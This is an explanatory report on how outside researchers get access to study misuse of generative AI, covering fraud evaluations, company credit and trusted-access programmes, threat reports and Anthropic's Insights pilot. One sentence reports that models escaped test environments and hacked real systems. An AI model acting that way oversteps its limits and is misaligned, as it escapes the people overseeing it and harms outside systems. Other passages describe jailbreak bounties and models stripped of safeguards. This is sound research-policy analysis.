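# How Outside Researchers Get Access to Study the Misuse of Generative AI

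## What misuse researchers need to see and who holds it

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. People use them through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to a model. Most requests are harmless, but some are for help with fraud, sexual imagery of children or of adults who never agreed to it, covert political influence, or breaking into computers. Researchers at universities, charities and public institutes want to know how common such requests are, how much harm follows and which safeguards work. The companies that run the models hold most of the evidence, and people disagree over how outsiders should get access to it.

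Misuse occurs when a person uses a generative model to cause harm or break the law. Someone who has a chatbot write texts that pretend to come from a bank is misusing it. Harm from a chatbot's own error, such as a wrong drug dose, is a different subject. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), a taxonomy of real-world cases, separates tactics that exploit what a model can do from tactics that attack the model itself. Fraud mostly falls in the first category, though a fraudster who tricks a model into doing something it would normally refuse is using both.

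An outside researcher wants a usable finding, meaning one that answers a stated question about misuse. Others must be able to check it, the researcher must be able to publish it, and a bank, a police force or the model's developer must be able to act on it. Suppose the question is whether a chatbot increases fraud by message, in which a stranger uses texts, emails or chats to trick someone into handing over money. Four kinds of evidence would help answer it, and different parties hold them.

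| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | What it tells the fraud researcher | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tests | A model's answers when a tester asks for harmful help | Whether a chatbot can supply workable scam material | Any tester with model access, the ability to send inputs and study what comes back |
| Usage records | The conversations and account data that a company stores | How often people try | The company |
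| Enforcement records | What the company detected, blocked, banned or reported, and on what grounds | How much the company stops | The company |
| Public outputs and victims' reports | Scam messages in circulation, complaints, police and press reports | What the fraud costs people | Victims, police, platforms, the public |

### From a test prompt to a victim's complaint

Model tests are the easiest of the four to get. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) report a large test they ran at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. They wrote scripts for romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. Each script had twelve fixed prompts, two for each of six stages from planning the fraud to evading detection and scaling up. One version of each script stated the criminal purpose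 and another hid it. Law enforcement and policy specialists checked the scenarios, and a language model graded the answers on a six-level scale. A score of four meant that a fraudster could use the material as it stood. Over 20,088 evaluations of fourteen models, 88.5% of answers scored two or lower, meaning a refusal or generic information, and 5.6% scored four or higher. For two models whose safety training someone had deliberately undone, the share at four or higher was 22.5%.

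That fairly answers whether chatbots would write a fraudster's material in 2025, the year of the newest models in the set. It covers text alone, and the testers made only low-effort attempts to get around the safeguards. They expect a more determined adversary would get more out of the chatbots.

Tests that come closer to studying victims also have limits. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) examines whether language models will run an advance-fee scam on an online marketplace, but models play both sides of every conversation, so there is no person to deceive. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) had real people judge phishing messages, but they knew the messages were simulated, and the study does not estimate how the same messages would perform in a real inbox.

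To learn how often people try to misuse generative AI, researchers need usage records, and they depend on what companies choose to release. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month, and up to three times as often as others use it to carry scams out. If both figures count the same sort of thing, people use ChatGPT for scams at least several hundred thousand times a month. But OpenAI gives no count of attempts and does not explain how its staff told one use from the other. Because outsiders cannot rerun the estimate, researchers cannot rely on it as a finding, even though it may be sound.

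Researchers can get data without going through the company, but none of the ways to do so is good for studying misuse. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that volunteers had agreed to share, for payment, through a commercial data provider. That is a sensible way to study ordinary users who get confused, but few fraudsters will sell their chat logs to a research panel. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed people inside the scam business, most of them survivors of trafficking whom criminal syndicates had forced to run romance scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the 145 insiders in the study, the team asked 34 about AI, from late 2024 onwards, and all 34 reported daily use of ChatGPT. Interviews of this kind establish that the practice is routine in the places the interviewees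 came from, but they give no rate for scammers at large or for ChatGPT's users.

Enforcement records cover only the misuse that a company noticed. OpenAI reported banning scam networks that it traced to Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Their operators had mostly asked for translations, messages to targets and social media content, and one centre had also used the chatbot to allocate desks and dormitory places. The account is detailed but doesn't give the total number of accounts or attempts. Such totals would need careful interpretation, because operators whom OpenAI bans often start again with small changes, so one gang may account for many bans.

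These records omit any misuse the company failed to notice. When Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam dialogues through three widely used moderation filters, including OpenAI's, the filters flagged none. Messages that build affection look innocent individually. No single company sees a whole operation either, so a researcher with all of one company's records would still see only part of the fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes offenders who combine models with websites and social media accounts, and who may use different models at different stages.

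The harm from misuse appears in public, if it appears at all. The FBI's complaint centre for internet crime counted AI separately for the first time in its report for 2025. Of 1,008,597 complaints, 22,364 referred to AI, with losses of $893 million out of $20.877 billion, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The bureau warned that the AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. A complaint refers to AI only if the victim suspected it, and a well-written text message gives little reason for suspicion. Specialists have the same difficulty. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of mobile message scams drawn from Reddit, acknowledges that it could not tell human text from machine text or measure how much models had contributed. Even when AI was clearly used, reports often omit which model the criminal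 used and how its defences performed. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* gives this gap as a reason for testing models directly.

### Success, frequency and severity

The most common way to confuse kinds of evidence is to treat a test result as a forecast. Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages for a week with two partners, a person whom the team had trained in scam tactics and a language-model agent. The volunteers did not know that either was a machine. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). The sample is tiny, and a person with six hours of training is not a professional scammer. If the gap is real, though, one would expect the compounds to have replaced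 their workers with software.

Insiders knew of models that handled first contact, but none described a model running the long trust-building stage on its own. They said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the API. The experiment could not have revealed this. A success rate is successes divided by attempts, and the tester decides how many attempts to make, whereas the number a criminal makes depends on prices, habits, policing and the available alternatives. If fraudsters ask a million times, a model that helps 5.6% of the time gives them 56,000 usable answers, while a model with a 46% success rate does no damage if nobody deploys it.

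Low frequency is just as poor a guide to severity. Complaints that mention AI made up 2.2% of the FBI's total for 2025 but 4.3% of the losses, or about $40,000 per complaint against $21,000 across all complaints. (Some of that gap may come from victims of large frauds looking harder into how they were fooled.) The loss in a single case can also be far above average. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), which compares research effort with recorded harm, discusses the 2024 fraud on the engineering firm Arup alongside voice-clone scams on families, which account for more of the reported incidents. An Arup employee sent $25 million after a video call on which every other participant was synthetic. A tally of incidents counts that fraud once, though it equals the losses in some 1,200 average FBI complaints.

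A deeper problem with raw counts is that a rise in reported incidents may mean that people report more readily, that more people use the system, or that each use does more harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses tools from epidemiology to separate these explanations. The analyst first fixes a question of the form "among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many suffer this harm per year?" and then estimates exposure and harm independently. A fraud researcher might ask how many of the people who receive scam messages written by a chatbot pay each year. If payments double while such messages triple, each message has become less dangerous, although the total damage has grown. Exposure is harder to estimate than harm because, for most kinds of AI harm, figures on use either do not exist or are not public. Mengesha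 and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a hundredfold.

Showing that a chatbot *increases* fraud may be the most awkward part of the researcher's question, because it requires knowing how much fraud there would have been without it. Mai and colleagues graded whether answers went beyond what a web search would turn up, but they relied on experts' sense of what a search would find and ran no comparison with people searching unaided. According to OpenAI's account of the networks it banned, the scammers used AI mainly to do familiar things faster and in more languages. If that is typical, AI affects fraud more through the volume of messages than through their quality, and grading the quality of single answers will largely miss the effect. Usage records from before and after scammers took up the tool, matched with victims' losses, would come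 much closer to measuring it.

### Access to models and access to records

Structured access is the usual name for giving people controlled access to a model under set conditions, instead of releasing it fully or not at all. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) presented this as a way to deploy models safely. A developer who publishes a trained model cannot take it back, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Shevlane proposed that developers keep the model on their own servers and let people use it remotely, as OpenAI did with its GPT-3 models. The developer can then vet users, limit their requests, watch for abuse and block those who break the rules. Shevlane also suggested using this system for outside research. Approved researchers might study a model's inner workings without getting a copy, and governments might require developers to allow some minimum level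 of this access.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) drew on 66 AI safety papers and 12 interviews to study "minimally sufficient access", the least access that still lets a researcher do the work. Their taxonomy has five parts: drawing outputs from a model, training it further, inspecting its internals, altering them, and obtaining background such as training data or earlier versions. Seven interviewees, all academics, described access as a significant factor in which projects they pursued. For testing how models behave, though, sending prompts and reading the answers was often enough.

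None of the five parts covers what other people have typed into the model, or what the company did about it. The omission fits the scope of Bucknall and Trager's papers, which dealt with how models work and how safe they are. Researchers who study fraud are studying a model's users rather than the model itself. A perfect research API of the kind Bucknall and Trager recommend would improve access to the data in the first row of the table above, but not to the data in the two company-held rows.

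Shevlane's arrangement helps explain why those records exist. A company that monitors its users to enforce its rules can build up a log of what they asked and a file on whom it banned. When people run a model on their own hardware, Shevlane points out, the developer has no direct way to monitor them. So there may be no central usage records for models like the two whose safety training had been undone, which gave fraudsters the most usable material in the British tests.

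How much access a researcher needs depends on the question, according to NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024). NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, lists three main risks of granting access: lawsuits against researchers, leaks of a company's secrets and safeguards, and exposure of the people whose data the researchers examine. People disagree about access partly because they weigh these risks differently. Defenders of company programmes would let the firms decide. Firms can give researchers credits, offer verified users trusted access with some safeguards relaxed, and answer outsiders' queries about stored conversations without releasing the text. Those most concerned with legal protection want a safe harbour, a promise or rule that companies will neither sue good-faith researchers nor close their accounts for testing a system uninvited. Those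 who want a legal right to data cite Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give non-public data to researchers vetted by a national authority. Others would assign the work to designated bodies, such as government testing institutes or the "trusted flaggers" whose reports of illegal content online platforms must prioritise under the same Act.

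## Company programmes that give researchers access to models

Supporters of letting companies choose who gets access argue that a developer can judge better than a court or a ministry what an outsider might do with a less guarded model, because it tests the model before release and watches how people try to abuse it afterwards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) favours more outside access, but accepts that a malicious evaluator could use an unguarded model to help with a cyberattack, and that leaked details of a safeguard's weak points would help other attackers. Tests can also go wrong without any malice. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that in the summer of 2026 models from several companies escaped their internal test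 environments and in some cases hacked into real systems.

Companies can also change their access rules quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let only about 40 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model too good at exploiting security flaws for wide release, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By October, under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual with a passport and a paid account could apply to use later Mythos models for defensive work, with a decision due in two days. Anthropic can correct a mistake by narrowing or withdrawing access when it sees activity that violates its policies. None of these changes required legislation, which would be unlikely to keep up with them.

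This is a good argument for letting companies control dangerous capabilities, but a weaker one for letting them decide who studies misuse. This is partly because a company would then choose the people who check its work, and partly because the access programmes companies have built so far are mostly for people who don't study misuse.

### Credits and fellowships

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits, which researchers can spend on any publicly available model within twelve months. Applicants need a post at a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, checks that applicants and their institutions are genuine. OpenAI lists "misuse potential" among its interests, but its usage policies still apply to everyone in the programme,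 and a researcher whose account OpenAI suspends has to appeal through the ordinary help centre.

Those policies forbid using the service to harm others. A test request for a phishing email may or may not break this rule, since nobody will receive the email. OpenAI will therefore pay for research into misuse without promising to allow the prompts that the research requires.

*What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes Anthropic's programme, which gives researchers $1,000 in credits, or more in rare cases, for work on AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) that the company considers high priority. Anthropic reviews applications once a month, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and does not explain rejections. The credits do not cover non-public models. Recipients must follow the usage policy even when red-teaming (attacking a system to find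 its weaknesses), and Anthropic's enforcement staff act whenever the share of an organisation's prompts that break the rules reaches a threshold.

A threshold based on the share of prompts that break the rules disadvantages anyone whose work consists of harmful requests. Suppose a criminologist wants to repeat the AI Security Institute's fraud tests on Claude. Half the scripts in those tests state a criminal purpose, so the criminologist might send 1,000 prompts and break the rules with 500 of them, a violation rate of 50%. A business that sends 100,000 prompts, ten of which break the rules, has a rate of 0.01%. Even a real fraudster who also uses Claude for homework and recipes would have a lower rate than the criminologist. Anthropic does not state the threshold in its description of the programme, so the criminologist cannot plan around it. The easiest way to keep the account is to send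 fewer or milder prompts, and either would weaken the study.

One of the two options Anthropic offers is an exemption for researchers who already work closely with one of its employees. The researcher can ask that employee to seek the exemption, and if the company agrees, it labels the account accordingly. This would meet the needs of a criminologist studying misuse, but only one who knows someone at the company.

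Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of prompts. Participants get free access to a model with the same safeguards as Anthropic's latest public one, and are authorised to attack it. The programme is mainly about biological threats, so it is no use for studying fraud. Security researchers can send jailbreaks for cyberattacks to a separate programme, which Anthropic launched for its Fable 5 model. Participants in the biological programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Unpublished work may well make Claude safer, but other researchers cannot check it and so cannot rely on its findings.

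The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April, comes closer to treating misuse as a subject in its own right, listing "high-severity misuse domains" among its priorities. Fellows work from September 2026 to February 2027 with a stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors, and the company expects each of them to produce substantial work such as a paper or a dataset. But they get no access to internal systems, so they cannot look up, for example, how often people ask ChatGPT for scam scripts.

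These grants for safety research are small compared with what the companies give scientists. Anthropic's AI for Science programme offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, fifty times the usual grant for safety research. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academics one year of access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month subscription, or about $2,400 each. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*, the scheme is for people in mathematics and the sciences rather than those who study AI itself.

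Less public information is available about other large developers. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, compared OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. It found that some of the six subsidised API access, few had an adequate appeals process, and none shared information about how people used their models. These findings date from August 2024, so they can't establish what Google offers now. The study left out Meta and xAI. This is weak evidence that they had neither a researcher scheme nor a channel for reporting harm, because the study concentrated on leading developers that had at least one of these but did not claim to list them all.

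### Tiers for trusted users

A trusted-access tier changes what the model will do for users whose identity the company has verified, rather than the price of access, as credits do. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a programmer who means to fix them or an attacker who means to exploit them. The wording is the same in both cases, so OpenAI tries to learn more about the user.

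OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how access levels change the models' responses, using a publicly known flaw in React, a tool for building websites. With default settings, GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. For a verified defender, it writes the exploit and a practice server to try it on, but refuses to run the exploit against a live website and suggests safer checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group for work such as authorised break-in tests, goes ahead and builds the attack.

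OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test of cyber skill. For verified users of GPT-5.5, the company adjusts its classifiers, the programs that screen for suspicious activity, to block fewer requests. OpenAI still blocks requests to steal credentials, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

Anthropic has offered three tiers of access for cybersecurity work since October 2026. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. They must show government photo identification, describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access, for offensive testing, is open only to organisations, with a default limit of 75 people in each. A testing firm must provide evidence such as an accreditation or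 recent public credit for finding a flaw. For the highest tier, which covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. By default, the company keeps data from everyone enrolled to watch for misuse.

A researcher who studies malware would probably get into Anthropic's Defense Access programme, since Anthropic lists individual researchers among those eligible and accepts applications from universities. One who studies romance scams or fake political accounts would gain nothing, because the programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards. Every tier also prohibits extortion, election interference and "any request with stated malicious intent". That last rule would exclude half of the British fraud scripts even if Anthropic created a tier for fraud. The conflict is fundamental to these schemes, because they admit people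 for defensive purposes and misuse researchers often have to imitate criminals.

Biology has a similar gap. Anthropic's Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development because the same knowledge could help someone do harm. The company therefore limits researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. It is working with the US government on a programme that will let life-science professionals use Mythos-class models for research and development, and has enrolled the first participants. A vaccine designer would fit that description, but it is less clear that it covers someone who wants to measure how much the model would help a would-be poisoner, even though the result matters a great deal for deciding how strict the safeguards should be.

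According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its cyber evaluators work with models that have reduced safeguards so that they can test capability accurately. However, Anthropic selects these testers, and its external researcher programme does not offer access to the same models.

Even with a generous access tier, researchers could answer only some questions using a model with relaxed safeguards, because they would no longer see what a criminal sees. They could study what would happen if the safeguards failed, but they would need the public version to study how well the safeguards protect people now. To measure how much a safeguard contributes, they have to send the same prompts to both versions.

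### What each level of access can reveal

Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do serious harm. They treat access to the model, information about it and time to study it separately, since a company can provide one without providing much of another. They propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine model access and information.

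| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can detect | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts and answers before release, in some cases with refusals or filters switched off; minimal information | Easily found jailbreaks, unsafe tendencies and a rough upper limit on harmful abilities | Smallest of the three |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also the probabilities behind the answers, the filters' responses and the chance to train the model further; substantial information | Hidden behaviour that prompting misses, and more accurate estimates of ability | Evaluators could work out parts of the design, and leaked test methods could help attackers |
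| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to the model's internal workings and its filters; comprehensive information | Dangerous abilities that prompts miss entirely, and internal signs of things such as lying | Evaluators could reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even its weights (the numbers that make it work) |

The step from AL1 to AL2 matters most when failures are rare. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, and then picks one. Someone who sees only the answers has to estimate those probabilities by asking repeatedly. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a million requests from fraudsters would produce it about a hundred times, but a tester must ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer in one pass. Some sampling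 is still necessary because harmful advice can be worded in many ways.

Further training also helps evaluators find out what a model can do. When a model refuses a task, prompts alone often cannot show whether it is able to do it. An evaluator who can retrain the model can remove its tendency to refuse and then test it on the task. The two most compliant models in the British fraud tests had been altered to remove this tendency.

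Outside evaluators also have limited time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which promises evaluators "appropriate" access, treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a week or less. A week is long enough to run existing tests but seldom long enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

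A researcher with credits falls below even AL1 on this scale. Charnock and colleagues place people who can test only the commercial product in a category called "no external access before deployment". The product's guardrails may hide what the model could do without them, its rate limits may keep samples too small, and the public already has the model by the time a tester finds a danger.

The taxonomy is sensible, but it is based on earlier literature and discussions with experts. It does not measure how many more dangers evaluators find at AL2 than at AL1, so a company cannot use it to judge whether the extra risk is worth taking in a given case. The information it covers also does not include users' conversations. The closest item is a list of the types of incident that the company tracks, from which a fraud researcher could learn that scams occur but not how often.

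### Models held back from the public

The gap in access between chosen evaluators and other researchers widened in November 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" he thought more capable models required. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model until January. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this delay does not affect the models already on sale.

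Researchers with credits therefore keep their existing access, but the credits cover only Anthropic's standard models, so they cannot test the models it is holding back. Meanwhile, METR and SecureBio, two organisations that evaluate AI risks, and the consultancy Accenture have evaluators inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". OpenAI also staggers its releases. In September it gave GPT-6 Astra to customers in its Daybreak programme before releasing it broadly, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

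A pause is good for the public, since people cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. But it is a problem for misuse research, because the classifiers that Anthropic found inadequate are also what outsiders would most like to examine. The company sometimes invites members of its bug bounty programme to attack classifiers before launch, but under the same confidentiality rules. It could let more people test the classifiers separately from the new model, which Charnock and colleagues count as white-box access. Outsiders could then look for weaknesses in the classifiers without getting answers from the model, although a leaked weakness would still help an attacker.

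In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) no longer treats voluntary arrangements as enough, at least for the gravest risks, and proposes legislation that would cover testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, and would have governments and industry ensure that such evaluators get sufficient access to models. Company access schemes need no law, but that is less of an advantage than it first appears if a company with some of the most detailed schemes wants a law as well. These proposals would help professional evaluators of catastrophic risk more than they would help a criminologist studying scams.

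### Whether credits are worth having

Credits give researchers only the access that any customer can buy. Anthropic implies this when it tells applicants who cannot wait for the monthly review that they can buy credits in the meantime. The programmes therefore add very little for a well-funded laboratory.

These programmes are worth more to researchers with little money. OpenAI says it particularly wants to help researchers with limited financial and institutional resources. Harrington and Vermeulen found that the cost of serious testing shut some researchers out, and they put subsidised access first among their recommendations. Ordinary customer access also suits many questions about misuse, because a fraudster usually has the same access as any other customer. But researchers need the model to stay the same long enough for others to repeat the work, and Harrington and Vermeulen found most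 developers too vague about which version, with which filters, a user was getting.

Researchers cannot buy permission to study misuse, but granting it need not take much work. Anthropic already has a way to label an account as exempt, and it already aims to verify applicants it does not know for Defense Access within two days. It could combine the two and offer misuse researchers a tier of their own. The hard part would be deciding whom to admit, since some fraudsters would certainly apply. A penetration tester can point to a certificate or a published discovery, whereas a criminologist has a university post and perhaps an ethics committee's approval, neither of which proves much about what will happen to the model's answers.

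The risk of giving access to a dishonest applicant depends on the subject. Someone who got help with a pathogen could do terrible damage, so companies have good reason to be strict there. Someone who got a scam script would gain less, because public chatbots already supply such scripts some of the time, as the British tests showed. The potential for harm is the companies' best argument for choosing who gets access, but it is weakest for everyday fraud. Yet neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's cyber scheme accommodates people who study such fraud.

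## Company misuse reports and outside queries of usage records

Outsiders with access to a model cannot see what other people do with it, but the company's staff can. One view is therefore that companies should investigate misuse themselves and publish the results. Company investigators can read everything an account has sent, including requests that look harmless on their own, and compare it with registration details and other accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT users who wanted help with phishing and writing scripts. At least one had registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, a link that an outsider testing the model could not have found.

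Company investigators can also act on what they find. In August 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. The network's members had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and scams involving fake police. An academic who found the same network in the same logs would have had to ask OpenAI to take those steps.

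Even the complete records of a user's account may show only part of an operation. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a likely Russian influence operation had used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models.

### Two recent threat reports

Companies publish these investigations as threat reports, which are collections of case studies about users they caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) summarises the Russian case. The Russian operators set up a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They appeared to control it through an invented person, and they recruited local people to do its research, apparently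 without mentioning Russia. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and their uses of ChatGPT included making fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators used invented journalists to place articles in news outlets.

OpenAI gives more detail than publicity alone would require. For instance, it says that much of the centre's published material appeared to be original work by the recruits, who believed the job was genuine, rather than AI text. A researcher who searched the centre's website for machine-written articles would probably have missed the operation.

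Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission). Anthropic says that the offenders used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that its Fable and Mythos-class models came up in only one case, which involved distillation.

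Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says that they are not typical, so nobody can work out from them how common any kind of misuse is, including misuse of the strongest models. Neither company's reports include the full conversations behind the cases. The companies have good reasons to withhold them, since the conversations may contain victims' details, and describing how investigators spotted one gang would help others avoid detection.

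### What outsiders can confirm

Some of the evidence in threat reports is public. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reproduces an image from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The image shows six accounts on the social network X posting text that matches a batch of comments from one ChatGPT account. Readers can look for the posts on X but have to rely on OpenAI to confirm that ChatGPT wrote them.

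People whose names an operation has used can also come forward. OpenAI said in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates. Their statements are good evidence that something was wrong with the institute, but they don't help show that the ChatGPT users were Russian. Those users hid their location with VPNs, and the evidence that identified them is in OpenAI's records.

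The best corroboration of a company's misuse report comes from separate investigations. The phishing accounts OpenAI reported overlapped with groups that two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity, were already tracking and that had appeared in public reports. When a security firm and an AI company identify the same group from different evidence, it is much less likely that either invented the group or misread the evidence.

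The main objection to relying on companies' reports appears in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo's August 2026 article for MIT Technology Review. AI researchers told Guo that companies release only the data they want others to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," said Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University. Reuel was talking about reports on general chatbot use. The objection goes too far when applied to individual threat cases, because outsiders have confirmed parts of several.

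The objection is right about totals, such as OpenAI's comparison of how often people use ChatGPT to spot scams and how often they use it to run them, which rested on "internal signals", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Outsiders also can't check how a company picks its cases. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, exposed accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI may have described the campaign accurately, but the company needs data centres, and nobody outside it knows whether its staff also came across covert campaigns that supported data centres.

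Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share. It holds 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 people had with 52 models between 2023 and 2025. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in panel in the United States. If, for illustration, one conversation in 2,000 involved misuse, the Observatory would contain about 12 cases and the Rutgers data about 1,700. The actual numbers are probably far lower, because offenders seldom volunteer their chats.

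### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, is Anthropic's tool for studying the company's usage records without showing anyone the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how the tool turns conversations into statistics.

1. The researcher writes a fixed set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets. Some are open, such as "what task is the user working on?", while others offer a list of answers or ask for a number. A screening question can restrict a facet to the conversations it suits.
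2. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations. Claude reads each one and answers every question about it. Ordinary software handles simple counts, such as the number of messages.
3. For open questions, Claude's answer is a short summary. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called K-means then sorts them into groups, or clusters, by putting each summary with the nearest of a set of centres and adjusting the centres until the groups settle.
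4. Claude writes a name and a description for each cluster, and related clusters can go together under a broader heading.
5. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, to protect privacy, or merges it with another.
6. The researcher receives the names, descriptions and sizes of the clusters, the tallies for the other questions, and tables showing how answers to one question vary with answers to another.

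Much depends on the summary Claude writes in the third step. A romance scammer might ask Claude to help a "widowed engineer" explain to a woman he met online why he can't take video calls. Claude might write that the user wants help with a long-distance relationship, and the conversation would join thousands of honest ones in a cluster about dating. If Claude suspected a trick, it would write a different summary, and the conversation would be grouped with the scams. Either way, the researcher would see only a slightly larger cluster, with no sign that the conversation had been hard to classify.

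Claude also puts each conversation in only one cluster per question, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chatbot website, cover more than one topic. Claude may therefore group a conversation that includes requests for a cake recipe and a fake invoice only under baking.

### The 2026 pilot

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams put their own questions to Insights. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's own usage data. The teams were the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford, and METR, the evaluator that also has staff inside Anthropic. Anthropic chose them because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to cope with a trial run. The teams needed Anthropic's agreement,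 whereas researchers who seek platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act apply to a national authority.

The work began in February. Anthropic's staff helped each team phrase its questions so that Insights could handle them, and its lawyers and privacy specialists reviewed the final versions. Anthropic ran and paid for the analysis, and its staff read every cluster description before passing the results on. The teams, who never saw raw conversations, had about 60 days to analyse the results and write a first draft.

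Each team had its own sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, while METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. All the conversations came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and the Claude Code users had also agreed to let Anthropic train models on their data. Anthropic excluded Team and Enterprise users and everyone who used the API. This omission matters little for most research on ordinary users, but it would matter more for a study of fraud, because a gang that automated its messages would probably use the API.

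The contracts let Anthropic review the teams' work on four grounds:

- users' privacy
- information that could help people break Anthropic's usage policies
- Anthropic's confidential information
- the accuracy of the research

The teams were free to publish anything else, including findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the teams described its method. The second ground clearly affects misuse researchers more than others, because a study of how criminals get round safeguards consists largely of information that could help people break the rules. A later section discusses how much independence such terms leave.

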